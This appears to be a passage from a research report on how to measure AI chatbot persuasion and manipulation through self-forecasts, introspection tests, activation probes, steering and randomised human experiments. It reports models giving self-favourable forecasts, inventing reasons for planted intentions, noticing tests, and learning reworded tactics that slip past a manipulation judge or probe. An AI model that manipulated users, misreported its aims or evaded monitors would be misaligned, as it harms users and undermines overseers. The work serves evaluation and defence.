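| The model's forecast for itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's forecast for "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
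| Other models' forecasts for themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model predicted its own behaviour better when it saw the questions, but it did no better when asked about itself than when asked about AI in general. Any predictive value in the forecasts therefore seems to come from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. Recent large models were no better than small ones at identifying what was distinctive about themselves.

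Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI in general. An evaluator who wants a forecast of manipulation should therefore ask how a capable AI assistant would behave as well as how "you" would, and treat a lower figure for "you" as probable bias.

If tests show that other chatbots are pushier about savings than about recipes, that suggests a new chatbot will be too. But the company still has to test the new chatbot to find out whether it is pushier than the others.

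### What models can report about earlier intentions

To state its aim accurately during a conversation, a model would need some access to what it was computing when it wrote its earlier replies. Otherwise, it could only reread the conversation and guess, as anyone else could. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic in four steps:

1. Ask a Claude model to say the first word that comes to mind when it reads a sentence.
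2. Replace its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. Ask whether it meant to say that word. It usually says that it was an accident.
4. Repeat the test, but add the pattern of activations associated with "bread" while the model processes the original sentence.

Adding the pattern before the word "bread" appeared, but not after, made the model more likely to claim that it had meant to say it. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on the text. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study.

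The same experiment shows how such an answer can mislead. The model claimed an intention that the researcher had planted, then invented a reason for it. If a user asks a travel chatbot why it recommended a hotel, the chatbot might give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the recommendation.

In another test, Lindsey told Opus 4.1 that he might add a concept to its activations and asked whether it noticed one. Under the best conditions, it detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials with no added concept. If reports of a hidden persuasive aim were equally reliable, and half of the chatbots an evaluator tested had such an aim, an admission would be strong evidence of one. A denial would lower the probability only from 50% to 44%, because most chatbots with the aim would deny it too.

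Reports of persuasive aims may well be less reliable than that. The experiments used single concepts that researchers had added, whereas an aim to persuade might develop over many replies and have no single pattern of activations. When Lindsey asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the added concept.

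A model's written reasoning can reveal a plan that doesn't appear in its reply, but it can also omit what influenced the reply. Reasoning that mentions no persuasive aim is therefore weak evidence that the model had none.

### From a stated aim to an effect on people

No published study appears to have compared a model's stated intent to persuade with its measured effect on people. Akbulut and colleagues found that more manipulation attempts did not reliably mean more persuasion, which suggests that even an accurate statement of intent would often be a poor guide to a model's effect.

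The same aim can also have very different effects. In an experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked to an AI agent that was steering them towards a negative belief. They moved 15.3 points towards it on a 100-point scale, but only 3.3 points when the interface pointed out the agent's manipulative tactics during the conversation. The agent had the same objective in both cases, so nobody could have predicted the 12-point difference from a truthful statement of that objective.

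Results also depend on whether the target is a person or a program. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 try to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. One target was a program that changed its choice only when it received relevant information. When o3 had to find out what the program knew and valued, it did no better than chance. With people as targets, o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders, but the advantage was statistically significant only when the persuaders had been told what their targets knew and valued.

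An experiment to test whether stated intent predicts persuasive effect could work as follows:

1. Train about 30 versions of a chatbot that differ in whether, and how strongly, they favour one side of an issue.
2. Ask each version about its aims, many times and in several wordings, in conversations that no participant sees.
3. Measure each version's persuasive effect on beliefs and actions in a randomised experiment with a single control group.
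4. Have people label persuasion attempts in a sample of the conversations.
5. Correlate the stated aims with the attempts, the attempts with the persuasive effects, and the stated aims with the persuasive effects.

The chatbots' aims should come from training, because a model can repeat an aim in its prompt, which the company already knows. Versions that all openly aim to persuade would be little use, since nearly all would give the same answer. The researchers should also ask a different model to read the conversations and guess each chatbot's aim. If its guesses predict the effects as well as the chatbots' own answers do, asking the chatbots adds nothing.

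With 29 independent versions, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. At 500 people per version, it would need about 15,000 participants including the control group, roughly as many as took part in the two petition experiments. Detecting a correlation of 0.2, as in the earlier calculation, would take about 190 versions. Researchers could first compare stated aims with attempts, which requires conversations but no measurements of belief or action. If the stated aims don't predict the attempts, they are unlikely to predict the effects, and researchers can skip the full experiment.

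## Reading the model's activations

A company that has its model's weights can record the model's activations, the numbers it computes while writing, rather than relying only on what it writes about its aims. Activations might reveal that a chatbot is steering someone towards a purchase even though each reply looks neutral. They might also predict how much people will be persuaded, but researchers have hardly begun to test that.

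### How a probe works

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes each token through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for the token, called its activations. In Llama-3.2-3b, which Jaipersaud and colleagues used for their persuasion probes, the list has 3,072 numbers. These depend on the token and all the text before it, so the activations at the end of a message can contain information about the whole conversation so far.

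A linear probe converts one of these lists into probabilities. Building one takes four steps:

1. Collect conversations labelled "persuaded" or "not persuaded".
2. Run the model on each conversation and record its activations, h, at one layer and one token, usually the last.
3. Find the weights W and constants b that make softmax(Wh + b) give high probabilities to the correct labels. Softmax is a function that turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
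4. Check the probe on conversations that played no part in its training.

The model's own weights stay the same throughout. With only two labels, the formula simplifies to

probability of "persuaded" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s), where s = w·h + b

Suppose h has only two numbers, 2 and −1, the probe's weights are 1 and 0.5, and b is −0.5. Then s = (1 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) − 0.5 = 1, and the probability is 0.73.

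The evaluator applies the probe after each turn of a conversation, giving the model only the text so far. This produces a series of probabilities, which may jump when the listener says yes.

### AUROC

Researchers often summarise a probe's performance as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen conversation in which persuasion succeeded higher than a randomly chosen one in which it failed, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

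Suppose three persuaded conversations score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unpersuaded ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each persuaded conversation with each unpersuaded one gives six pairs. The persuaded conversation scores higher in five of them, and the exception is 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores would leave it at 0.83, but a company that raised an alarm at scores above 0.5 would then flag nobody. AUROC also doesn't reflect how common each kind of conversation is, so a probe with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when it is used to find something rare.

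### Probes for success, strategy and personality

Jaipersaud and colleagues trained one probe to detect whether the listener had been persuaded and another to distinguish between appeals to logic, emotion and credibility. Five more estimated the listener's Big Five personality traits. Each needed only about 100 synthetic examples per label.

The outcome of each training dialogue was fixed in advance. In one, a resident argued for new neighbourhood rules with a member of the homeowners' association board, whose prompt required clear acceptance on that character's third turn. The "persuaded" label therefore shows which script the language model was following, not that the arguments changed anything.

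The researchers then tested the probes on two existing collections of conversations. DailyPersuasion contains synthetic dialogues of about ten turns. PersuasionForGood contains conversations of about twenty turns, in which one paid participant asked another to give part of their pay to Save the Children. The main test of the success probe used 186 conversations from DailyPersuasion and 401 from PersuasionForGood.

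| Probe and test conversations | Source of the correct answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success, synthetic | Labels from GPT-4 | AUROC of 1 at the second-last turn, but low for most of the conversation |
| Success, human | Whether the listener chose to donate | AUROC highest at turns 8, 10 and 12, lower at the start and end |
| Strategy, human | Answers from GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model | Closer to those answers on most turns than Llama's own answers were |
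| Personality, human | Human personality scores | Best of three methods for extraversion, but worse than asking Llama for conscientiousness |

Jaipersaud and colleagues plot the success probe's AUROC for each turn of the human conversations but don't give a number for its peak. Asking Llama directly whether the listener had been persuaded gave peaks at nearly the same turns.

The strategy result is weaker than it looks. GPT-4 and a human annotator had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.33 when they labelled the strategies, so the researchers used GPT-4.1-Nano's answers as the standard instead of human labels. The result shows that the probe matches GPT-4.1-Nano's answers more closely than Llama's own answers do, but the probe and GPT-4.1-Nano could both be wrong about the strategies.

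The success probe's 95% accuracy on complete synthetic conversations is also easy to misread. The error rates published with it imply that at least 92% of those conversations were labelled "persuaded", so always answering "persuaded" would have done about as well. The probe did much better than that strategy on the listener's individual replies, classifying about 91% correctly when roughly half were persuaded ones.

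The probe's clearest advantage is speed. Applying it takes about 3,000 multiplications, while running the model takes about 3 billion for each token. This comparison applies only when the activations are already available, as they are for a company running its own chatbot. An evaluator who has only transcripts must first run a model on them, but can then apply several probes at every turn. Asking a model questions requires running it again for each one.

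### Recognising agreement and forecasting it

The success probe was most accurate on the turns where listeners usually said whether they would donate. This suggests that the probe detects agreement after a listener has expressed it, which is much easier than predicting it.

Individual conversations show the same pattern. In one, the probe's estimated probability of persuasion fell sharply when the listener wrote "I just can't see doing that". It rose again at the end, when the two people wished each other a good day, although the listener still hadn't agreed to give anything. Deleting "No" or "Not" from a refusal also greatly changed the estimate. The probe was evidently responding to the wording of the answer, and partly to politeness.

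Text that came after the decision made the probe less accurate. Someone might agree to donate at turn 10 and then spend ten turns discussing how to pay. An evaluator who reads the score only at the end could miss that agreement.

A forecast would have to work before the listener decides. The success probe did relatively poorly over the first seven turns, but the personality probes came closer to forecasting the outcome. Jaipersaud and colleagues flagged a conversation as unsuccessful if the listener's agreeableness score was below 0.2 or the neuroticism score was above 0.8. At turns 3 to 5, this rule caught a large share of the unpersuaded listeners with few false alarms.

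That could be an early warning, but the timing is unclear. The researchers say the success probe was most accurate in the same window, and elsewhere they put its peak accuracy at turns 8 to 12. Perhaps they counted only the listener's turns here, in which case the window runs from turn 6 to turn 10 and some listeners had already answered. They had also found the pattern by looking at a few conversations from the same collection, so it needs testing on new ones.

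The test conversations may also have made the probe's task easier. Persuasion succeeded in most conversations in both collections, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write more unsuccessful ones. These generated refusals may be clearer than real ones and more like the synthetic dialogues the probe was trained on. Suppose half of the unpersuaded conversations were generated, and the probe ranked all of them below every persuaded one. An AUROC of 0.6 on the real conversations would then give an overall AUROC of (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.8.

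Even if the probe had predicted these donations perfectly, that would not have shown that it predicts persuasive effect. Some donors may have been willing to give before the conversation started, and there was no control group to measure how many. Llama also only read the transcripts, so its activations contained no information about the persuader's aims beyond what was in the text.

A probe that recognises agreement is still useful for research. Someone studying a million old conversations could use it to find the ones in which people seem to have changed their minds, and then read those. But a company that wants to know whether people donated doesn't need a probe, because it can count the donations.

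### What activations could add

Users see only the chatbot's text, so two chatbots that write the same words to the same person in the same circumstances will have the same effect, whatever their activations. An evaluator who knew enough about the person and could extract everything relevant from the text would therefore learn nothing more about that conversation's effect from the activations.

No text classifier is that good, so activations may still improve predictions in practice. An evaluator could also use them to estimate what the model is likely to write next or to other users, which the text of a single conversation doesn't show. For example, if a travel chatbot's activations reliably differed when a sponsor had influenced its recommendation, a probe could detect the bias in one conversation, whereas detecting it from the text would take thousands of conversations.

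*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of deception research, similarly argues that internal monitoring is attractive mainly because traces of a model's intent may remain in its activations even when its output hides them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes can detect deceptive intent and high-stakes conversations, often earlier and with less computation than text classifiers. A company could run a probe while the model is writing and hold back a reply before anyone reads it.

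There is also some evidence that probes can predict what a model will choose. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained probes on two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, to predict which of two tasks the model would pick. The researchers found a direction in the activations that tracked the model's preferences as the prompt changed them. Questionnaires have mostly failed to track such changes. A similar probe for persuasion could help estimate a model's propensity to persuade, but not how much it sways people when it tries.

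Deception probes have proved less dependable when conditions change. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour, cites findings that a detector's performance varies with the setting and the type of lie. It also cites warnings against treating a probe's score as direct access to a model's beliefs. *AI Deception* adds that attackers can manipulate activations to get past a monitor. A developer could also accidentally defeat a probe by training the model until the probe's score looks good.

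Each probe also works with only one model. A Llama probe can't be used on Gemma, because the two models' activations have different lengths and the number in a given position means something different in each. A company can therefore use a probe to compare prompts for one chatbot, but to compare two models it would need a probe for each, and a score of 0.7 from one might not mean the same as 0.7 from the other.

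### Representing an intent without acting on it

A chatbot may not act on a persuasive aim, even if a probe correctly finds that aim in its activations. A recent experiment on a different kind of intent found a large gap between intent and behaviour.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages in which someone shares something they made and wants either admiration or criticism. Each pair of messages ended with identical words, such as a sentence presenting a birdhouse, and only the earlier words showed what the sender wanted. Kwon recorded the model's activations just before it replied.

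On Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, a probe identified the sender's wish in all 120 messages. To check that it wasn't just matching phrases, Kwon wrote each wish in eight different ways, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. A classifier based only on which words appeared scored 48% on the same test, no better than chance.

When senders wanted admiration, the model gave it without adding unrequested advice in only 65% of replies. Three human raters, who didn't know which replies came from the normal model, found a similar rate, 71%, in a smaller sample.

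The probe's accuracy was 100% on all six models, but the share of replies that respected a wish for admiration ranged from 57% to 93%. An evaluator who knew that a model represented the wish therefore could not tell how often the model would respect it.

Kwon's probe detected the user's wish rather than an aim of the model's own, and a chatbot that fails to act on what a user wants may have a different problem from one that has learned to sell supplements. But the result shows that being able to read information from activations, even perfectly, doesn't establish how much that information influences the reply. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers need to be careful about what they conclude from finding information in a network.

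This affects estimates of how many people a chatbot influences. If a probe finds a persuasive aim in 20% of conversations and the model acts on it in a quarter of those, the model's propensity to attempt persuasion is 5%. Evaluators can measure the second fraction only from the text of the replies.

### Steering as a causal check

A probe finds a pattern that accompanies a behaviour. To test whether the pattern helps to cause it, researchers can change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains. In activation steering, they add a fixed list of numbers, v, to the activations while the model writes:

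new h = h + αv

Researchers can steer a model by adding a vector v to its activations, multiplied by a number α that sets the strength. To find v, they often average the activations over examples that show a behaviour, then subtract the average over examples that don't. If adding v makes a chatbot push harder for a donation, and subtracting it makes the chatbot push less, v probably has some causal role in that behaviour.

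Steering often fails to give such a clear answer. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering works on average for many behaviours, but its effect varies from one question to the next and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Braun found it more reliable when the training examples all differed in roughly the same direction, and when the activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along that direction. Braun suspects that steering fails when no single straight direction represents the behaviour well. Steering too strongly can also make the text worse, which could reduce persuasion by itself.

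Persuasion seems to be one of the difficult cases. Besides the "evil" and sycophantic directions already described, *Emergent Persuasion* tested a direction built from 36 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair attempting persuasion and the other not. The replies came from the same benchmark used for the test, which should have helped, but the direction still did not reliably make Qwen2.5-7B attempt persuasion unprompted.

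The model could have made more attempts to persuade. When the researchers retrained it on examples of an "evil" persona, its rate of unprompted attempts on conspiracy topics rose from 23% to 70%. Retraining it only on arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study, with the deceptive ones removed, raised the rate to 59%. That dataset covers harmless subjects, so a company that trains a chatbot to argue well for ordinary claims might also make it more likely to argue for conspiracies.

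Steering's success can depend on details of the method, so its failure doesn't prove that persuasion has no usable direction. In Kwon's experiment, steering with a difference of averages at layer 24, where the probe was most accurate, didn't produce the intended behaviour. Steering at layer 30 with the probe's own weights did, raising the share of replies that respected the wish for admiration from 65% to 98%. Kwon changed both the layer and the direction, so it isn't clear which mattered. *Emergent Persuasion* tried three layers one at a time and then every layer at once, but didn't try a direction taken from a trained probe.

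Even when steering changes the behaviour, adding a large enough list of numbers may force that change by a route the model wouldn't normally use. At the strength that worked best, Kwon's steering could make the model ignore an explicit request for criticism. Researchers should therefore compare v with random lists of the same size, and use the smallest strength that has an effect.

Researchers can also use steering to test how changes in a model's activations affect people. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used randomised trials in which a steering vector set how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users. Because α can take any value, the researchers could vary this behaviour in small steps and measure people's responses at each one. The outcomes concerned motivation and wellbeing, so the study provides no evidence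 about persuasion, but persuasion researchers could copy its design. If stronger steering along a supposed persuasion direction changed more minds, the direction would have a causal effect on users. An evaluator would still need to show that the model's activation along that direction without steering predicts this effect.

### Testing a probe against effects on people

No published study seems to test whether a score from the persuading model's own activations predicts a persuasive effect measured in a randomised experiment. Jaipersaud and colleagues' donation data come closest, but they involve a different model and have no control group.

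A better test would use one model throughout and work as follows:

1. Write many versions of the chatbot's instructions, covering several topics, and randomly assign people to them or to a control conversation.
2. Record the activations only while the chatbot writes its first message, and stop before the person replies.
3. Measure the persuasive effect of each version on beliefs and actions once the conversation is over.
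4. Train the probe on some topics and use it to predict the effects on others.
5. Give text-only methods the same material and compare their predictions with the probe's.

Stopping before the person's reply prevents the probe from detecting an answer already given. Testing on held-out topics matters because people are easier to persuade on some topics than others, so a probe could score well just by identifying the topic. For example, it might learn that attempts to persuade people about recycling usually succeed, which would be useless for predicting persuasion about vaccines.

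The text-only methods should include a count of factual claims, which has already predicted attitude effects fairly well across prompts, and a strong language model's guess at the effect. They also need the chatbot's hidden instructions and anything the person wrote beforehand, since the activations reflect both. Otherwise, the probe might predict better only because it had more information.

Kwon's experiment shows how much such controls can matter. When the wording revealed what the sender wanted, the probe was 100% accurate even at layer 6. On unseen phrasings, its accuracy fell to 74% at that layer and reached 100% only at deeper layers. Without this kind of control, a persuasion probe could score well just by detecting a few giveaway words.

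Showing that a probe predicts persuasive effects better than the alternatives would be expensive. Suppose the probe's predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with those effects, and the best text method's predictions have a correlation of 0.5. If the two estimates had independent errors, an experiment would need about 160 conditions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 500 people per condition, that is 80,000 people before counting the control groups, slightly more than the total in the three experiments of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Testing both methods on the same conditions should reduce the number, but probably not enough for a company to pay for the experiment before every release.

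Researchers may not need new participants, however. A model's activations depend only on its weights and the text it processes, so anyone with the weights, instructions and transcripts can recompute them later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested open-weight Llama models under many conditions and used randomisation to estimate the effect of each. Running those models on the saved conversations would recover the persuading model's own activations, and researchers could then test a probe against the effects already measured on people.

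## Choosing and combining measures

A company can rarely run every test on every version of its chatbot, so it should choose measures that suit the decision it faces. Some decisions require only a quick ranking of versions, while others require an estimate of how many people the chatbot will persuade.

### Four decisions

A company training a model saves many intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and has to choose between them. It needs a rough ranking within hours, which is too little time to recruit people, so output measures suit this job best. If the company is worried about effects on attitudes, it can start by counting the factual claims in each checkpoint's output, since this count has predicted attitude effects fairly well across prompts. Simulated users can also help if they have already ranked a few checkpoints in the same order as people did.

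The company needs to know how large the effect is before it decides on release, so it has to run a randomised experiment on people. It should ask participants for their opinions if the harm would be a false belief, and record their actions if the harm would be something they do. It should also test the chatbot with the safeguards that users will get. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending*, the researchers thought that safeguards on health topics might have made Gemini 3 Pro more cautious and repetitive, which could partly explain why it was least effective on those topics. A test with those safeguards is poor evidence about a version that a customer has retrained to remove them.

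Once the chatbot is in use, the company can count how many conversations people have and how often the chatbot tries to persuade them, which a paid experiment can't show. If the chatbot tries in about 2% of conversations, the company needs to score a random sample of about 8,400 to estimate that rate to within 0.3 percentage points. The logs have no control group, but the company can create one by keeping a random group of users on the old version for a few weeks. It can then compare the two groups' purchases to see whether the new version leads more people to buy a sponsor's product.

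Live monitoring is also a check on the earlier tests, since a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. The blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Argon, a Google model from autumn 2026, is much more aware of being tested, though it is unclear how much this affects the results.

Researchers who study how persuasion works need to change a possible cause and measure the effect, for example by randomly assigning some chatbots to use guilt or by steering a model's activations. A probe can be useful to them even if it predicts persuasive effect too poorly to guide a release decision.

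### What each measure costs

Participants in the petition experiments earned about £12 an hour, so a 15-minute session costs about £3 per person. If we assume for simplicity that the recruitment platform adds a third, the total is about £4.

Scoring text is far cheaper. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) gives the model's introductory price as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At this price, a judge that reads 3,000 tokens and writes a 50-token verdict costs about two-thirds of a cent per conversation, or $65 for 10,000. A judge that reasons at length before answering would cost more.

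| Measure | Set-up cost | Cost per use | Access needed | Main threat to validity | Factor it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User self-report (opinions) | Low: questions and a control conversation | £4 per person, with hundreds of people per version | A working chatbot | Opinions can change without behaviour following | Effect per attempt, for beliefs |
| User behaviour | Moderate: a real petition, charity or product | £4 per person plus any bonus, often with over a thousand people per version | A working chatbot and a record of what people do | The act may be much smaller than the one that matters | Effect per attempt, for actions |
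| Output measure | Moderate: definitions, and replies labelled by people | About a cent per conversation | The text of the replies | The judge may be wrong, or the feature may not persuade anyone | Share of conversations with an attempt |
| Simulated users | Low to build, high to calibrate | Cents per conversation | A working chatbot and a second model | They may respond differently from people | Effect per attempt, once calibrated |
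| Model self-report | Very low | Less than a cent per answer | A way to put questions to the model | Answers often don't match behaviour | Share of conversations with an attempt, if validated |
| Internal measure | Low to train, very high to calibrate | Almost nothing while the model is running | The model's weights | The probe may detect the topic, or agreement already given | Share with an attempt, or effect per attempt, once calibrated |

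Usage records supply the remaining factor, the number of conversations.

Human studies have become easier to set up. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind has published all the materials needed to repeat its experiments.

The self-report row covers only opinions that the evaluator compares with a control group's. Asking users whether the chatbot influenced them is just as easy but much less reliable. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) describes a study in which 86% of participants followed Claude's advice, but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had played a role in their decision. Some of the 86% might have made the same choice anyway, so the figure does not measure Claude's persuasive effect. Still, an evaluator who relied on participants' accounts of Claude's role could have missed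 a large effect.

### How many people an experiment needs

A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here δ is the smallest effect the evaluator wants to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7, rounded up. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ.

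For a yes-or-no outcome, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who say yes. Suppose 20% of the control group signs a petition and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 25%. The two values of σ² are 0.160 and 0.188, which average 0.174. Each group therefore needs 16 × 0.174 ÷ 0.05², or about 1,100 people. The other rows of this table use the same formula.

| Effect to detect | People per group | People in two groups | Price at £4 each |
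|---|---|---|---|
| Signing rises from 20% to 25% | 1,100 | 2,200 | £8,800 |
| Signing rises from 30% to 32% | 8,600 | 17,200 | £68,800 |
| Opinion shifts by 0.15 standard deviations | 710 | 1,420 | £5,680 |
| The same shift, adjusting for prior opinion | 260 | 520 | £2,080 |

The last row assumes that people's opinions before and after the conversation correlate at 0.8, so that the adjustment multiplies σ² by 0.36.

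Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Because effects fade, follow-ups need larger samples. If 40% of a 0.15 shift remains after a month, the evaluator has to detect a shift of 0.06, which takes 1,600 people per group even with the adjustment. It takes more if some participants drop out or if opinions measured a month apart are less strongly correlated.

Testing a chatbot that only occasionally tries to persuade takes even more people. If it argues in 10% of conversations and each argument shifts opinion by 0.15 standard deviations, the average shift is 0.015, and an experiment on ordinary conversations would need about 26,000 people per group. The company can save most of that money by estimating the 10% from scored text and the 0.15 from an experiment in which the chatbot always argues. But that experiment may overestimate the effect, since Kalla's study suggests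 that an argument slipped into an ordinary conversation may be much weaker than an open one.

### The price of calibrating a probe

Running a probe costs almost nothing, but checking whether its score predicts persuasive effect requires the experiments it is meant to replace. The experiment proposed earlier for stated aims could also test a probe. With 29 versions and 15,000 people, it could detect a correlation of 0.5 and would cost £60,000.

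For the same money, the company could run 29 separate experiments on attitudes at £2,080 each. Calibrating a probe therefore makes sense only if the company expects to test many more than 29 versions. If it wanted to compare 500 checkpoints, direct experiments would cost over £1 million, so the probe would be worth calibrating even if it were fairly inaccurate. But a probe with a correlation of 0.5 would account for only a quarter of the variation in effects, so it could help the company choose which checkpoints to study further but would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release one.

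The company can use the same £60,000 study to test other measures. If it keeps the conversations, instructions and model weights, it can later compute claim counts, tactic counts and any number of probe scores, and compare them with the effects it has already measured. Trying more measures on the same 29 versions makes it more likely that one will fit by chance, so the company should confirm the best-fitting measure on new versions.

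### A staged plan for ten versions

If the company has ten versions of a chatbot and wants to release one, it can use cheap measures on all ten and expensive ones on only a few.

| Stage | Versions | Measures | People | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All ten | Manipulative tactics, factual claims and their accuracy, probe scores | None | About $65 for the judge, plus the cost of generating 10,000 conversations |
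| 2 | Five | Opinions, before and after | 1,560 | £6,240 |
| 3 | Two | Petition signing | 3,300 | £13,200 |

In stage 1, each version has the same 1,000 conversations with simulated users, some with an instruction to persuade and some without. The company can record probe scores and the chatbot's own answers about its aims, but should not use them to choose between versions until it has validated them.

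Stage 2 tests the version the company most wants to release, the two highest-scoring of the others, and two drawn at random from the five lowest-scoring versions. If the company's preferred version is among those five, the two are drawn from the other four. Stage 2 assigns 260 people to each version and another 260 to a single control group.

Testing the low-scoring versions is essential, because otherwise a company can't find out whether the screen is missing persuasive ones. Suppose version C uses manipulative tactics in 20% of its replies and version G in 1%, but both shift opinions by 0.2 standard deviations. A company that tested only C would find a high score and a large effect, and might conclude that the score predicts persuasiveness. If it also tested G, it would find the same effect despite the much lower score.

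Two random draws can still miss a problem. If two of the five low-scoring versions are highly persuasive, there is a 70% chance that the draw includes at least one of them. A company that finds this too low should draw three, which raises the chance to 90% and adds £1,040 to the bill.

Stage 3 tests the company's favourite version again, along with whichever other version shifted opinions least, because the petition experiments found little sign that effects on attitudes predict effects on signing. With 1,100 people per group, the experiment can detect a rise in signing from 20% to 25%.

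Using new participants in stage 3 also avoids relying on a stage 2 result that was low by chance. If all five versions in stage 2 had a true effect of 0.15 standard deviations, the one that looked least persuasive would appear, on average, to have an effect of about 0.11. A company that stopped at stage 2 would probably think its chosen version was safer than it is.

The human stages cost about £19,400. Measuring signing for all ten versions would take 12,100 people and £48,400, and the same people could also rate their opinions. Staging saves £29,000, which is small for a company that trains its own large models, so a company with only ten versions might as well test them all. Staging is more useful when there are hundreds of checkpoints or many settings to cover. King reports that success at manipulating people in one domain did not predict success in another. Repeating stages 2 and 3 for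 three domains in each of three countries, as Google DeepMind's researchers did with their own design, would cost about £175,000.

One round of this plan measures effects for only five versions, so it can expose a bad screen but can't validate a good one. If the company runs the plan with the same measures for six releases, it will have results for 30 versions, about enough to detect a correlation of 0.5. It may need more, because versions of the same model resemble one another.

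### Training against a measure

A measure that predicts persuasive effect well can stop doing so once a developer uses it to change the model. Using it only to choose between finished versions does limited harm. Suppose a score correlates at 0.5 with persuasive effect, and a company picks the lowest-scoring of ten versions. On average, that version's score will be about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean and its effect about 0.8 standard deviations below, so the company gets about half the improvement the score suggests.

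Training is riskier because it changes the model repeatedly, in whatever way lowers the score. If a judge penalises false deadlines, a chatbot that used to write "This offer ends tonight" might learn to write "Someone as careful as you would want this settled today", which the judge passes. The share of flagged replies could fall from 30% to 3% with no change in how many people buy. The old correlation between score and effect came from models not trained to avoid the judge, so it doesn't apply to this chatbot.

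A linear probe, with its score s = w·h + b, can fail even more directly. If training subtracts the same multiple of the probe's weights w from the activations h in every conversation, so that h becomes h − cw, the score falls by c|w|². The model's later layers could learn to compensate for the shift, so that the model writes exactly the same replies as before, with the same effect on users. The lower score would then wrongly suggest that the persuasion had gone.

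Google therefore avoids training directly against the systems that monitor its models, or using their outputs as a training signal, according to a passage from the Argon safety report that thezvi quotes. The company says it does this so that it can continue to monitor the model's written reasoning. Its safeguards on live conversations also include what it calls introspection probes. thezvi suggests that indirect pressure may nevertheless be making written reasoning harder to monitor.

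A company that wants to train its chatbot to manipulate less can use one judge for training and another for evaluation. The second judge should use different examples and preferably come from a different developer. It will also gradually become less reliable if the team keeps choosing training methods based on its judgments. The company should therefore repeat the human experiment on versions of the chatbot from before and after training.

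If the tactics have almost disappeared but the effect is unchanged, the model may have learned tactics the judge can't detect. The old tactics may also never have added much, as Akbulut and colleagues' public policy results suggest. Reading a sample of the new conversations can help decide between these explanations.

### What developers and regulators do

Google DeepMind has published the most detail about how it tests for manipulation. In September 2025, it introduced a "critical capability level" for manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). Such a level marks the point where a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe additional harm could reasonably result. A chatbot that has a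 small effect on each of millions of users might therefore not qualify.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applied this level. To measure propensity, the company had one chatbot play a user facing a decision while Gemini talked to it. An automated system counted manipulative cues in these conversations and in those from the human study. The increase in cues since Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Kowal and colleagues noted, appeared whether or not the model was told to persuade.

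In the efficacy study, 610 people in Britain either talked to a model or read flash cards. The model had instructions to persuade them and a set of manipulative tactics it could use. Both Gemini models changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most metrics, and did not differ significantly from each other. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level. It relied mainly on the efficacy study because the framework focuses on the harm that manipulation leads to, rather than the harm of having one's reasoning bypassed.

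It was right to rely on human results, but Kowal and colleagues' objection to the study's size is valid. The persuasive condition had 421 people. Even if each model had that many, and about 30% of people signed or donated, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 9 percentage points between models. The study also had no uninstructed condition, so it estimates what someone misusing the model could achieve rather than how it affects ordinary users.

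Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, still describes the manipulation level as exploratory. Google DeepMind listed this version, from April, as its latest in July 2026. The framework contains a staged design of its own:

- A new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first external release, with an exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers.
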